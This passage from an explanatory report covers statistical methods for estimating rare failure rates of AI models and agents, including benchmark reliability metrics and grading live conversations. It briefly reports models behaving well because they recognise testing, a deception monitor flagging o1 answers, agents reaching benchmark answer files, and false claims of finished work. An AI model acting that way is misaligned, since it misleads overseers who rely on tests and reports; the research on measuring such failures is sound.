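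But a factor of two is a low standard. Kaur shows how to derive a stricter one from how bad each kind of error is. A regulator who starts with even odds that a model is unsafe, and thinks releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, should want those odds to shrink a hundredfold. That raises the boundary to about 1 in 11,000. The budget of 100,000 tests is also an assumption. A developer that uses a model to grade the tests could run many more, if the grader is accurate enough for such low rates.

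The refund trial's 30,000 clean conversations support the claimed failure rate of 1 in 10,000 at 95% confidence. By this measure, though, they raise the odds of a rate of 1 in 20,000 over a rate of 1 in 10,000 by a factor of only 4.5.

Kaur concludes that in a test of 520 prompts, passing every prompt is stronger evidence than a single failure whenever the risky rate is above 1 in 750, and 1.4 times as strong at a rate of 1%. The arithmetic is right, but the conclusion needs qualifying because at 1% both results favour the safer hypothesis. At that rate, a risky model should fail about five times in 520 prompts and an acceptable one two or three times, so a single failure is fewer than expected from either. A single failure counts against the model only if the risky rate is below 1 in 375. Passing every prompt is therefore stronger evidence than a failure that points the other way only when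 the risky rate is between 1 in 750 and 1 in 375. For rarer failures, one failure roughly doubles the odds that the model is risky, while passing every prompt barely changes them.

If testers can reproduce a failure, they also know that the model can fail in this way, a question that passing every test would leave open. For a harm such as working instructions for a weapon, knowing that the model can fail may matter more than knowing how often it does.

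Kaur works at the research arm of APIsec, a security vendor. This doesn't affect the calculations above, but Kaur also concludes that a skilled attack campaign can yield more evidence per trial than a fixed list of prompts, which suits APIsec's business. That conclusion depends on how well the campaign distinguishes safe models from unsafe ones, which is a question for red-team testing.

### Related prompts

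All these figures assume independent tests. Testers often produce a large set of prompts by rewording a smaller one, and a model that handles one version of a prompt well will probably handle the others well. Survey statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of tests by the design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of versions of each prompt and ρ measures how alike their results are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical.

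Suppose the retailer can't wait for live customers and writes 1,200 test scenarios, each in 25 wordings, to reach 30,000 tests. If ρ is 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, and the tests provide about as much evidence as 8,800 independent ones. If there are no failures, they support a limit of about 1 in 2,900 instead of 1 in 10,000. Kaur warns that the correction is only approximate and recommends modelling the dependence directly. One standard model, the beta-binomial, gives a limit of about 1 in 4,900. If every wording of a scenario gave the same result, the trial would be equivalent to 1,200 tests and support a limit of only 1 in 400.

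The retailer also can't estimate ρ from a trial with no failures, so it has to assume a value or take one from an earlier trial that had some. Real conversations can also be related, for example when one fraudster opens fifty chats or one mislabelled product causes the agent to make the same mistake all day.

Kaur illustrates the confusion this causes with the model card for Claude 2, which Anthropic published in 2023. On four of 328 test prompts, the model gave a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal, which puts the rate per prompt between 0.33% and 3.09%. But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, and readers cannot work out how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful, so they cannot calculate the rate per response, which is more relevant to users. In nine such documents from AI developers, Kaur found only one harm rate reported with exact counts of both failures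 and tests.

Asking each question once has the opposite drawback. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful questions to five open models. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its single most likely answer to each question, 1.6% of the answers were harmful. When it answered each question 10,000 times with the usual randomness, 74% of the questions drew at least one harmful answer. Grading errors may explain part of the rise. Even if every answer were harmless, a grader that wrongly flagged one in 10,000 would flag at least one answer to about 63% of the questions. But grading errors probably don't explain most of the rise, because Olmo-3-7B reached only 18% with the same grader.

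Kaur also considers a model that behaves well because it recognises it is being tested. All the results then depend on that one inference, so running more tests adds very little. In the extreme case, 30,000 conversations without a failure would amount to a single observation.

### From test prompts to live use

Suppose the agent fails every time a customer asks for a refund on a gift card, and the test set has no gift cards in it. The retailer could run a million tests without a failure and then see one within an hour of opening. Kaur makes the general point that a clean result limits the failure rate only on the kind of inputs tested, and that extending the limit to live use requires an assumption linking the two.

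It is enough to assume that no kind of conversation is more than *c* times as common in live use as in the test. The live failure rate is then at most *c* times the test rate. With *c* equal to 5, the retailer's 30,000 clean tests would support a claim that the live failure rate is at most 1 in 2,000. The assumption fails in the gift-card case because those conversations occur in live use but not in the test, so no value of *c* is large enough. The specification avoids most of this problem by requiring test conversations to be drawn at random from live traffic. The retailer then only has to assume that next month's customers will resemble this month's, which may well be false after Christmas or once fraudsters discover the agent.

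Published benchmarks are much further from live use. Kaur compared two of them, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real questions from a public collection of chatbot conversations. By two measures of textual similarity, the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real questions. We would expect this of prompts written to provoke harm, and it doesn't show how well they represent real attackers. Kaur knows of no large public collection of attack traffic that could be used to test that, and thinks building one matters more than enlarging the benchmarks.

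### The classical limits

Engineers reached similar conclusions about ordinary software long before anyone applied them to language models. In 1993, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA published *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. By the rule of three, showing that software meets aviation's target of one catastrophic failure per billion hours would take three billion hours of testing without a failure. That is about 342,000 years on one computer, or 34 years on 10,000 computers in parallel.

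Engineers had hoped to avoid this much testing by having separate teams write several versions of a program and using the most common output. If each version failed independently once in 100,000 hours, two would rarely fail together. Butler and Finelli replied that programmers tend to make mistakes in the same difficult places, and that proving independence at such low rates would take as much testing as proving reliability directly. The same objection applies when a developer adds a second AI model to check the first and multiplies their failure rates, particularly if both were trained on similar data.

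In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, also from 1993, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini examined how much confidence a failure-free test should give an observer. Someone who starts with no particular opinion about a system's failure rate, and then watches it run for *t* hours without a failure, should give it a probability of *t* / (*t* + *s*) of surviving another *s* hours. After 1,000 failure-free hours, the system has an even chance of lasting 1,000 more and about one chance in a million of lasting a billion. An engineer who expects it to last a billion hours must have been almost as confident of that before the test. Littlewood and Strigini doubted that other available evidence, such as a good development process, could justify such strong beliefs.

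Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied the arithmetic to automated vehicles in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that automated vehicles were no worse, a company would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour, would take 12.5 years. As with the two versions of the refund agent, comparing two failure rates takes much more testing. Showing that the cars were 20% better than human drivers would take about 11 billion miles, or 500 years with the same fleet.

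A developer can run thousands of copies of a model at once on recorded conversations, so tests that would take a fleet of cars centuries may take a data centre a few days. The developer still has to pay for grading, and the recorded conversations have to resemble live ones.

### Adding prior evidence

The RAND calculation assumes that nothing is known about the car's safety when road testing begins, although its makers have by then spent years on design reviews, simulations and closed-track tests. Xingyu Zhao, Strigini and colleagues objected to this in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019). Their alternative, conservative Bayesian inference, lets an assessor count the earlier evidence while guarding against overoptimism.

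Ordinary Bayesian methods require a complete set of prior probabilities, one for every possible failure rate, and few people can defend such a thing. The conservative version asks for much less. In a simple case, the assessor says only that the failure rate is below some low value ε with probability θ. Many sets of prior probabilities are compatible with that statement, and the method adopts the least favourable. It assumes that a good system sits exactly at ε, and that a bad one sits just above the limit *b*, where testing is least likely to expose it. After *n* clean tests, the assessor's confidence that the system meets the limit is at least

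θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − *b*)ⁿ].

Suppose the retailer has good reason to be 90% sure, before testing, that its agent fails less than once in 100,000 conversations. It would then need about 8,300 conversations without a failure, instead of 30,000, to be 95% sure that the agent meets the limit of 1 in 10,000. It would need none if it were already 95% sure before testing, and about 32,700 if it were only 50% sure, which is slightly more than the rule of three requires.

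In the last case, the reduction in testing comes entirely from the prior belief, so an overconfident assessor could conclude that no test is needed. For conventional software, the belief may have a solid basis. The agent's payment tool rejects refunds above $200, and an engineer can read the few lines of code that do so, or even prove them correct. A belief about the model itself has no such basis, because its developers often can't explain its behaviour and a good record from the previous version may not carry over. Conservative Bayesian inference is therefore most useful where ordinary software provides most of the protection, and least useful for failures that only the model can prevent.

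### Failures too rare to observe

Developers mostly measure rare failures by running many tests and counting the failures. In 2024, OpenAI ran a deception monitor over its o1 model's answers to 100,000 synthetic prompts, and the monitor flagged 0.17% of the answers (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026, *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*). That works for failures as common as one in 600, but estimating a rate of one in a billion to within about 10% would take around 100 billion runs (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026, *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*). Several groups have therefore looked for ways to learn about rare failures without waiting for them to happen.

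#### Extrapolating from the worst inputs

A prompt that gets a safe answer on one attempt may get a harmful one on the ten-thousandth. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls the chance of a harmful answer the prompt's elicitation probability. Even if a test produces no failures, some prompts have higher elicitation probabilities than others, and the highest few indicate how high the probability is likely to be for the worst prompt in a much larger set.

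An invented example shows how the forecast works. Suppose the worst prompt in a typical hundred has an elicitation probability of 1 in 9 million, and the worst in a typical thousand has 1 in 3,000. The natural logarithms of these probabilities are about −16 and −8, so making the set ten times larger halves the logarithm. If the pattern holds, the logarithm will be −4 for the worst prompt in 10,000, a 2% chance of drawing a harmful answer, and −2 for the worst in 100,000, a 14% chance. Jones and colleagues fit this relationship to the ten worst prompts in the test. They have reason to expect it to hold often, based on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with floods and other record events.

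They tried it on two Claude models and their base versions, with prompts that asked for instructions for making dangerous substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk from the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth in 86% of cases. Across all the test sizes they tried, 72% of forecasts were that close, and the method underestimated the risk about a third of the time. In most of these experiments, they measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence or keyword, because estimating the chance of any harmful answer would have taken too many samples.

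The method assumes that test prompts and live prompts come from the same source. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, show mathematically that the forecast usually overestimates risk, but that it underestimates risk when live use includes a rare and dangerous kind of input that the test missed. The refund agent could have this problem if one customer in 5,000 pastes in a forged policy update, because a test of 1,000 conversations will probably contain none. Schwarzer and Niekum suggest training models so that their failures are easier to forecast. With the simplest version of this training, models often became more predictable by getting worse, so they had to block any update that would raise a task's risk.

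#### Sampling from a less safe version

Importance sampling estimates the rate of a rare failure by testing an altered system that fails more often, then correcting for the alteration. Suppose the supplier of the refund agent's model makes an altered copy that grants unauthorised refunds in one conversation in ten, and sees 100 failures in 1,000 runs. A language model assigns a probability to every word it writes, so the supplier can calculate how likely each failed conversation would have been under the original model. If each is a thousand times less likely under the original, it counts as a thousandth of a failure. The 100 failures then add up to 0.1, and dividing by 1,000 runs gives a rate of 1 in 10,000. The supplier would have needed about a million runs of the original model to see 100 failures directly.

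The same identity applies to inputs. Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* describes drawing more of the inputs likely to cause the behaviour and weighting each by how common it really is.

Angell and colleagues make the altered copy by steering, or adding a fixed pattern to the model's internal activity that pushes it towards harmful answers. Yang and colleagues instead retrain the copy, penalising it for differing too much from the original. Their method reached much lower rates, but most of the events they measured were appearances of particular words, which they chose because the true probabilities could be calculated independently. The saving in computing also shrank quickly as the events became more complicated. It was at most 35-fold for three words in a set order and at most 11-fold for three words in any order.

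The estimate is trustworthy only if the altered copy fails in every way the original does. Suppose the original sometimes overpays because it misreads dates and sometimes because it acts on a false story, while the copy overpays only because of false stories. The estimate will leave out the overpayments caused by misread dates, and the results won't show that they are missing. Reichherzer and colleagues observed this on programming tasks that a model could get wrong in several ways. On one task, reweighting gave a rate 77 times too low. On another, a single unusual failure carried so much weight that the estimate was 11 times too high.

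Reichherzer and colleagues' own method uses extrapolation instead of reweighting. Training a model to stop making a mistake changes the probability of each next word. The researchers reverse that change and exaggerate it until the mistake is common. In their main example, a model has to compare two secret codes in the same amount of time every time, so that an attacker can't learn anything from the delay. The trained model almost never fails at this, but the amplified version failed in 124 of 1,024 runs. From those failures, the researchers calculate how fast the failure rate changes with the degree of amplification, and they extend the trend back to the trained model. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the directly counted rate, and the worst was about eight times too low. The method assumes that the logarithm of the failure rate changes linearly with the degree of amplification,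 which held fairly well in these tests but hasn't been proven in general.

#### Approaching the failure in stages

Multilevel splitting breaks one rare event into a series of more common ones. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) explains the method in detail. A tester might grade how close each conversation comes to an unauthorised refund by whether the agent discusses an exception to the policy, offers one, prepares the payment or sends it. The tester keeps the conversations that reach one stage, makes small variations on them, and measures how many reach the next. If one in ten conversations reaches each stage from the one before, the probability of an unauthorised refund is 1 in 10,000, but each step needs only enough runs to measure a probability of one in ten.

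Parulekar and Liu apply this to the internal activity of very small models, for events with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. They vary the activity according to a statistical model fitted to it, so any error in the fit affects the estimates. The best method depended on how they scored errors. When they penalised underestimates heavily, as a safety regulator might, a rival method that tended to overestimate did better.

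*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) tests commercial systems through the ordinary paid interface, since its method needs no access to the model's internals. It estimates how often models produce runaway answers, which cost money and block other users. Claude Sonnet 4.6, at its high reasoning setting, ran past 20,000 tokens (words or parts of words) on about 1 prompt in 3,000. GPT-5.4 did so on about 1 in 76, and in nearly every such case it used its whole token allowance on hidden reasoning and returned no text. The estimate for Claude took 3,700 runs, in which direct sampling would have found about one runaway answer.

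These figures apply to artificial prompts that Eshra and colleagues assembled from random points in a small model's vocabulary. The prompts hardly resemble what a customer would type, and using a different small model to generate them changed some estimates by a factor of up to 100. The researchers therefore present the results as a way to compare models under the same conditions, not as failure rates in live use.

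| Work | Models | Lowest rates | Cost or saving | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angell and colleagues | Five open models | About 1 in 10,000 | 500 samples, 10 to 20 times fewer than direct sampling | The steered copy fails in the same ways as the original |
| Yang and colleagues | GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2 | 1 in a billion | Over 800 times less computing for single words rarer than 1 in 10 million, on GPT-2 | The retrained copy covers every route to the event |
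| Reichherzer and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | About 1 in 100,000 | About 1,000 graded runs, where direct counting can take hundreds of thousands | The logarithm of the rate follows a straight line |
| Eshra and colleagues | Ten open models, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | About 1 in 4,000 | 3,700 runs | The artificial prompts are a fair basis for comparison |

#### What the retailer could use

Importance sampling and the amplification method need the model's weights or its full word probabilities. A retailer that rents its model has neither and would have to ask the supplier to run the tests. As these researchers use them, both methods also mostly measure how often a model fails when given the same prompt repeatedly. The refund agent's failure rate is an average over thousands of different customers, and small differences between them can matter a great deal. Angell and colleagues had another model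 reword their harmful questions without trying to trick the model being tested. For one question about spreading xenophobia, Phi-4's chance of a harmful answer rose from about one in a million to 19%. An accurate estimate for one wording may therefore be wrong for another.

The assumptions in the table are hard to check at the failure rates where the methods would be most useful, because checking them requires the direct count that the methods are meant to replace. For now, a developer can use such estimates to decide which failures to investigate first, but they are weak grounds for certifying that a system meets a limit.

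Rejecting a system is easier. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that searches for harmful answers to a given prompt and adds up the probabilities that the model assigns to those it finds. If the grader is right about each answer, the true chance of a harmful answer is at least this total, however many the search missed. A total above the limit therefore shows that the model fails on that prompt, but a total below it doesn't show that the model passes, because there may be harmful answers that the search didn't find.

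## Controlled experiments on the reliability of AI agents

A failure rate doesn't show whether an agent always fails on the same tasks or occasionally fails on all of them. Suppose a retailer has two refund agents that each succeed in 90% of conversations. The first gets every gift-card request wrong, a tenth of the total, and nothing else. The second has a 90% chance of success on any request. The retailer can make the first agent dependable by sending gift-card requests to staff, but it can't fix the second this way. If eight customers in a row bring the second agent the same request, the chance that it handles all eight correctly is 0.9⁸, or 43%.

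### Repeated runs

To tell such agents apart, researchers run each task several times. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) proposed a measure called pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds in all *k* separate attempts at a task, averaged over tasks. When *k* is 8, the first refund agent scores 90% and the second 43%. Another measure, pass@k, is the probability of at least one success in *k* attempts. It suits programming, where someone can test several attempts and keep one that works, but a customer usually gets only one attempt.

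To estimate pass^*k* for a task, testers run it *n* times, count the successes *c*, and calculate the share of all possible groups of *k* runs that contain only successes, C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*). If an agent succeeds in four of five runs, six of the ten possible pairs contain only successes, so its estimated pass^2 on that task is 0.6.

τ-bench tests AI agents on customer service tasks for a shop and an airline, with a language model playing the customers. In 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o completed about 61% of the shop tasks on a single attempt, but its pass^8, the chance of completing the same task on all of eight attempts, was only about 25%. If every task had been equally hard, pass^8 would have been about 2% (0.61⁸), so GPT-4o must have been much more reliable on some tasks than on others.

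The gap persists in newer models. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026) reports three runs of 555 customer-management tasks. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran coding agents five times on each of 100 change requests written by experienced engineers.

| Benchmark | Model | Average success | Success in every run |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRM-Agent-Bench (3 runs) | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 85.5% | 78.2% |
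| | Claude Opus 5 | 83.3% | 73.5% |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.6% | 75.1% |
| ExpertCrowd-SWE (5 runs) | Claude Opus 5.5 | 26.6% | 9% |
| | GPT-6 Astra | 23.4% | 15% |
| | Claude Fable 5.1 | 8.6% | 1% |

On both benchmarks, the models' ranking depends on the column of the table. Opus 5.5 earned full marks at least once on 47 of the coding tasks, against 36 for Astra, so it is better for a user who can check several attempts. Astra is better for a user who needs the first attempt to be right. The coding figures are low partly because Vrdoljak and colleagues selected tasks that are hard for current models and because the table counts only runs with full marks.

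An AI agent's overall score can stay the same between runs even when its results on individual tasks change. In *ComponentBench* (2026), GPT-5 mini passed 52.5% of 278 tasks in each of two runs, but 17.3% of the tasks changed result. Overall scores can also vary by chance. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) collected 60,000 attempts at a standard set of coding problems and found that a model's single-run score varied by 2.2 to 6 percentage points, depending on the run selected. A two-point gain that a developer reports from one run may therefore be due entirely to chance.

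Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, examined 180 passes that five recent models had recorded on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. In 68 cases, the model's five runs did not all give the same result. The repeats also tended to do worse than the recorded pass, as we would expect if some passes were lucky. But five runs is a small sample. On a different benchmark, the researchers found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave unstable results on 25% of 87 tasks. When they repeated the exercise on 50 of those tasks, the figure was 46%.

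### Four dimensions and twelve metrics

Repeating a task under identical conditions tests only one part of reliability. Rabanser and colleagues identified four concerns common to how engineers assess aircraft, reactors, cars and industrial plants: consistency (behaving the same way each time), robustness (coping with changed conditions), predictability (recognising when failure is likely) and safety (limiting the harm from failures). They measure these with twelve metrics, each on a scale from 0 to 1.

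| Dimension | Metric | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed on a task |
| | Mix of actions | Similarity between runs in how often the agent takes each type of action |
| | Order of actions | 1 minus the share of steps to edit to turn one run's sequence into another's |
| | Resources | Falls as cost, time and number of calls vary more between runs |
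| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy when tools fail, divided by normal accuracy |
| | Environment | Accuracy with renamed fields and new data formats, divided by normal accuracy |
| | Prompts | Accuracy on reworded requests, divided by normal accuracy |
| Predictability | Calibration | 1 minus the average gap between stated confidence and actual success rate |
| | Discrimination | Chance that a random success has a higher confidence rating than a random failure |
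| | Brier score | 1 minus the average squared difference between confidence and result (1 or 0) |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks in which the agent breaks no rule |
| | Harm | 1 minus the average severity in tasks where it breaks one |

Outcome consistency is (2p − 1)², where p is the agent's success rate on a task. A success rate of 90% gives 0.8², or 0.64. At 50% the score is 0, because the next result is unpredictable. At 0% it is 1, the same as for an agent that always succeeds. With few runs, the score tends to be somewhat too high. Five runs cannot split evenly between success and failure, and chance often makes the split more uneven, so an agent that succeeds half the time has an expected score of 0.2 over five runs instead of 0.

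The two action metrics can differ widely. Suppose the refund agent looks up the order, checks the policy and pays on one run, then on the next run checks the policy before looking up the order and paying. Both runs have the same mix of actions, so the mix metric is 1. The order metric is only 0.33, because turning one three-step sequence into the other takes two edits.

The overall reliability score is a simple average of consistency, robustness and predictability, using the Brier score for predictability. It excludes the safety score because an average would hide rare violations. An agent that behaves perfectly in 99% of tasks and causes a disaster in the other 1% has a safety score of 0.99, and including that score would raise its overall score.

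### The experiment on 15 models

Rabanser and colleagues tested models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on two benchmarks, GAIA and the airline half of τ-bench. The models ranged from Claude 3 Haiku, released in March 2024, to Gemini 3.5 Flash, released on 19 May 2026. GAIA has 165 questions that require browsing the web, reading files and reasoning in several steps. The airline half of τ-bench has 50 tasks, but earlier researchers had found errors, such as wrong answer keys, in 24 of them, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26.

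Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers turned off random word selection where the model allowed it, so the remaining variation came from sources such as rounding differences in the hardware. They acknowledge that this may make agents look more reliable than they would be at settings chosen for accuracy.

The researchers then changed one thing at a time. GPT-4o rewrote each request in five ways, with typos and abbreviations like those of real users. In another condition, tool calls had a 20% chance of hitting a fault such as a timeout or a server error. In a third, the researchers renamed data fields and changed date formats without changing the content. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100, and GPT-4o checked the record of the run for broken rules.

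#### Consistency and robustness

Rabanser and colleagues publish their scores on Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, where outcome consistency ranged from 0.55 to 0.87. The least consistent agent was right 50.3% of the time. The least accurate agent was right 16.7% of the time but scored 0.80 for consistency, partly because repeatedly failing the same task counts as consistent. This makes the metric less independent of accuracy than they intended. *SEATauBench* (2026) instead divides pass^k by the average success rate, so tasks that an agent always fails do not affect the result.

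Agents tended to choose similar actions from run to run but in a different order. Small models were often at least as consistent as large ones, possibly because large models can find more ways to do a task. Compute use also varied widely, especially on GAIA, which makes costs hard to budget.

Most agents handled faults and changed formats well, and many scored close to 1. But the fault test may have been too easy. In the published pseudocode, the software around each tool retries a failed call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of recovery. All three retries fail for only about one fault in ten, so an agent would see an error in about 2% of calls.

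Rewording hurt performance more, with scores from 0.76 to 0.96. The drops were largest on GAIA, where an agent that misreads a question can spend the whole task searching for the wrong thing. τ-bench allows only a few valid actions, which limits the effect of a misreading.

#### Confidence

An agent is well calibrated if it succeeds on 80% of the tasks where it states 80% confidence, but calibration alone does not make its ratings useful. Suppose the refund agent handles 70% of requests correctly and states 70% confidence on every request. It is perfectly calibrated, but staff cannot use the ratings to decide which requests to check. Now suppose it rates its successes at 95% and its failures at 30%. Its calibration score falls from 1 to about 0.88 because the ratings no longer match the success rates, but staff can now catch every failure by checking the requests with low ratings. The Brier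 score improves from 0.79 to 0.97.

Calibration improved markedly in newer models, particularly Claude models. Discrimination did not improve on GAIA, and it got worse in some recent models. Across both benchmarks, discrimination ranged from 0.54 to 0.75, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and the most accurate agent on the tracker had one of the two lowest scores. On the airline tasks, every agent was overconfident, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 could raise their accuracy even modestly by declining the tasks with their lowest confidence scores. A retailer would therefore be unwise to use the refund agent's confidence to decide which chats go to staff.

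Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability matters most when nobody reviews the agent's work. In their view, an agent that fails unpredictably on one task in ten may be a useful assistant to someone who checks its output, but it would be unacceptable running unattended.

#### Safety

Newer models broke fewer rules, and most violations were of low or moderate severity. The most common violation on the airline tasks was a wrong amount of money, such as an excessive refund. This failure would worry the retailer most, but 130 conversations per agent are far too few to show whether it happens less than once in 10,000.

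### How much reliability improved

Rabanser and colleagues found a small rise in reliability over two years of model releases, mostly on τ-bench. They found almost none on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors.

How far reliability lags behind accuracy depends partly on the scales. The agent with the lowest overall reliability on the tracker scores 0.69 and is right 16.7% of the time, while the agent with the highest scores 0.87 and is right 74.6% of the time. The gain in reliability looks small beside the gain in accuracy partly because a score of 0.69 leaves little room to rise. As a share of the first agent's distance from a perfect score, the gain is 58% for reliability and 70% for accuracy, a much smaller contrast.

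The individual metrics are better evidence. The two agents differ in accuracy but score almost the same on coping with reworded requests (0.83 and 0.84). The choice of scale can't easily explain this similarity, which supports the narrower claim that an agent can become much more accurate without becoming less sensitive to wording.

Nobody seems to have repeated the full experiment on models from the second half of 2026, and the tracker still lists the original 15 agents. Newer studies of repeated runs measure only consistency, and their results are mixed. On Terminal-Bench, one of two benchmarks that Sediqin and colleagues used, 58% of GPT-5.6 Sol's passes were on tasks with unstable results, compared with 30% for its successor, GPT-6.1 Sol. Claude Opus 5.5 also varied less than Opus 5 on Terminal-Bench, but more on the other benchmark. In *OpenGameEval* (2026), which tests agents on game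 programming, the success rate was still about 31 points lower when agents had to succeed in all five attempts rather than at least one.

### Objections to the method

Rabanser and colleagues argue that even capable agents need separate tests of reliability. They agree that an agent with perfect accuracy would be perfectly consistent, but current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks. They think accuracy is likely to stay below 100% for the foreseeable future because developers keep writing harder benchmarks. Until that changes, two agents with the same accuracy can differ as much as the two refund agents above.

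Consistency is also not always desirable. A brainstorming tool that produced the same ideas every time would score well on consistency but be useless. The lecture notes *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) add a mathematical reason: choosing at random can be the best policy when planning for the worst case. For example, a retailer that inspects some returned parcels should pick them unpredictably, because fraudsters could learn a fixed rule. Rabanser and colleagues reply that users can reweight or drop any dimension that conflicts with their purpose. For the refund decision itself, consistency seems clearly right, since two customers with the same claim should get the same answer.

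That flexibility makes the overall score harder to defend, because the equal weights are only a default. The tracker's second-place agent beats the leader on consistency and robustness but loses on predictability. A buyer who never looks at confidence ratings should prefer the second-place agent on those grounds, but that agent also broke a rule in 6% of tasks, against 2% for the leader. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) adopts many of the same metrics but does not combine them. It requires testers to set a minimum result for each metric before the runs begin. Minimums suit a specification better than an average does, because an agent cannot make up for careless payments by handling typos well.

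The safety scores depend on GPT-4o's judgement, a limitation that Rabanser and colleagues list and hope to address with human checks. The formula they use to convert its ratings is also lenient. GPT-4o's instructions class exposing personal data as high severity, rated 6 to 8 out of 10, but the formula treats ratings in that range as medium and gives them half weight. For comparison, Vrdoljak and colleagues limited model-judged criteria to 0.85% of the total marks in their coding benchmark because they were concerned about bias.

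Success on τ-bench depends only on whether the database ends up in the right state. An agent passes even if it skips the identity check before refunding the right person. The skipped check may show up in the separate compliance score, but the run still counts as a success in the accuracy, consistency and robustness scores. Pan and colleagues would count it as a failure, since their definition of failure covers unacceptable conduct as well as wrong results.

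### Experiments and live data

An experimenter can find out why an agent fails, which is hard to do from records of live use. Suppose a retailer notices that its agent gives worse results to customers who write in abbreviations. The agent may be misreading the abbreviations, or those customers may bring harder problems. An experimenter can separate the two explanations by sending the same request with and without abbreviations. The experimenter also knows how many times the agent tried each task, a number that public accounts of failures in real use rarely give.

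This control makes the experiments less realistic. While checking their GAIA set-up, the researchers found that agents could reach a file containing the answers, and that some had gone directly to websites where the answers were posted. File names also included the benchmark's name, from which a model could have inferred that it was being tested. The researchers fixed these problems before publishing the final results, but models will always be able to recognise a public benchmark more easily than a real customer's request.

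The customers in τ-bench are language models following a script. They can act confused or insistent, and some try to persuade the agent to break its policy, but they have no money at stake.

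## Failure rates observed in live use

Real customers have money at stake and don't follow a script, so records of live use can contain failures that no experimenter thought to test for. OpenAI uses such records to estimate failure rates for ChatGPT. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) describes estimates for 19 kinds of failure, from helping with violence to falsely claiming that work is finished, based on roughly 200,000 or more conversations per model. OpenAI also uses these rates to check the forecasts it makes before releasing a model.

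### From conversations to a rate

The refund agent's specification already defines an unauthorised refund, so the retailer can start by drawing a random sample of conversations to estimate how often the agent fails. Staff would find more failures per hour by reading only the chats that led to complaints, but they couldn't estimate the failure rate from those chats alone.

A random sample contains few rare failures. If the true rate is 1 in 10,000 conversations, a sample of 200,000 will contain about 20 failures, and the 95% interval for the rate estimated from 20 failures is about 0.6 to 1.5 per 10,000. The report should give this range along with the unit.

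Companies can sample only the records they are allowed to read. OpenAI's search for unknown problems in ChatGPT covers only users whose settings let the company use their data to improve its models. Business customers often forbid such use in their contracts, and they probably give models different work. Suppose a developer can read 70% of its model's conversations, and the model fails in 1 of every 10,000 of those but five times as often in the other 30%. The overall failure rate is then 2.2 in 10,000, which the developer could not discover by sampling more of the conversations it can read. The retailer avoids this problem because it holds all its own logs. Sheahan and Carroll's rates also come from ChatGPT, which has far fewer agentic conversations than Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, so they are weak evidence about agents.

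Few organisations can pay people to read 200,000 conversations, so an AI model usually grades them. People then label some of the same conversations without seeing the model's grades. Comparing the two sets of labels gives the grader's sensitivity (the share of real failures it catches) and its false-flag rate (the share of good conversations it wrongly flags). Both depend on the information the grader has. For instance, a grader can more easily detect that a model hid its uncertainty if the grader has the model's reasoning text, which outside evaluators generally can't get.

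### Correcting for the grader's errors

Suppose the refund agent fails in 1 conversation in 10,000, and the grader catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 0.1% of good conversations. In a million conversations, the agent fails in 100, and the grader catches 90 of those failures. It also flags about 1,000 of the 999,900 good conversations. If the retailer counts all 1,090 flags as failures, its estimate of the failure rate will be nearly eleven times the true rate.

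The same grader does well when failures are common.

| True failure rate | Flags per million conversations | Real failures among them | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 90,900 | 90,000 | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 9,990 | 9,000 | 90% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,899 | 900 | 47% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,090 | 90 | 8% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1,009 | 9 | 1% |

Such a grader is also poor at detecting progress. If the retailer halved its agent's failure rate from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000, flags per million would fall only from 1,090 to 1,045, and chance alone often produces a difference that large between two samples.

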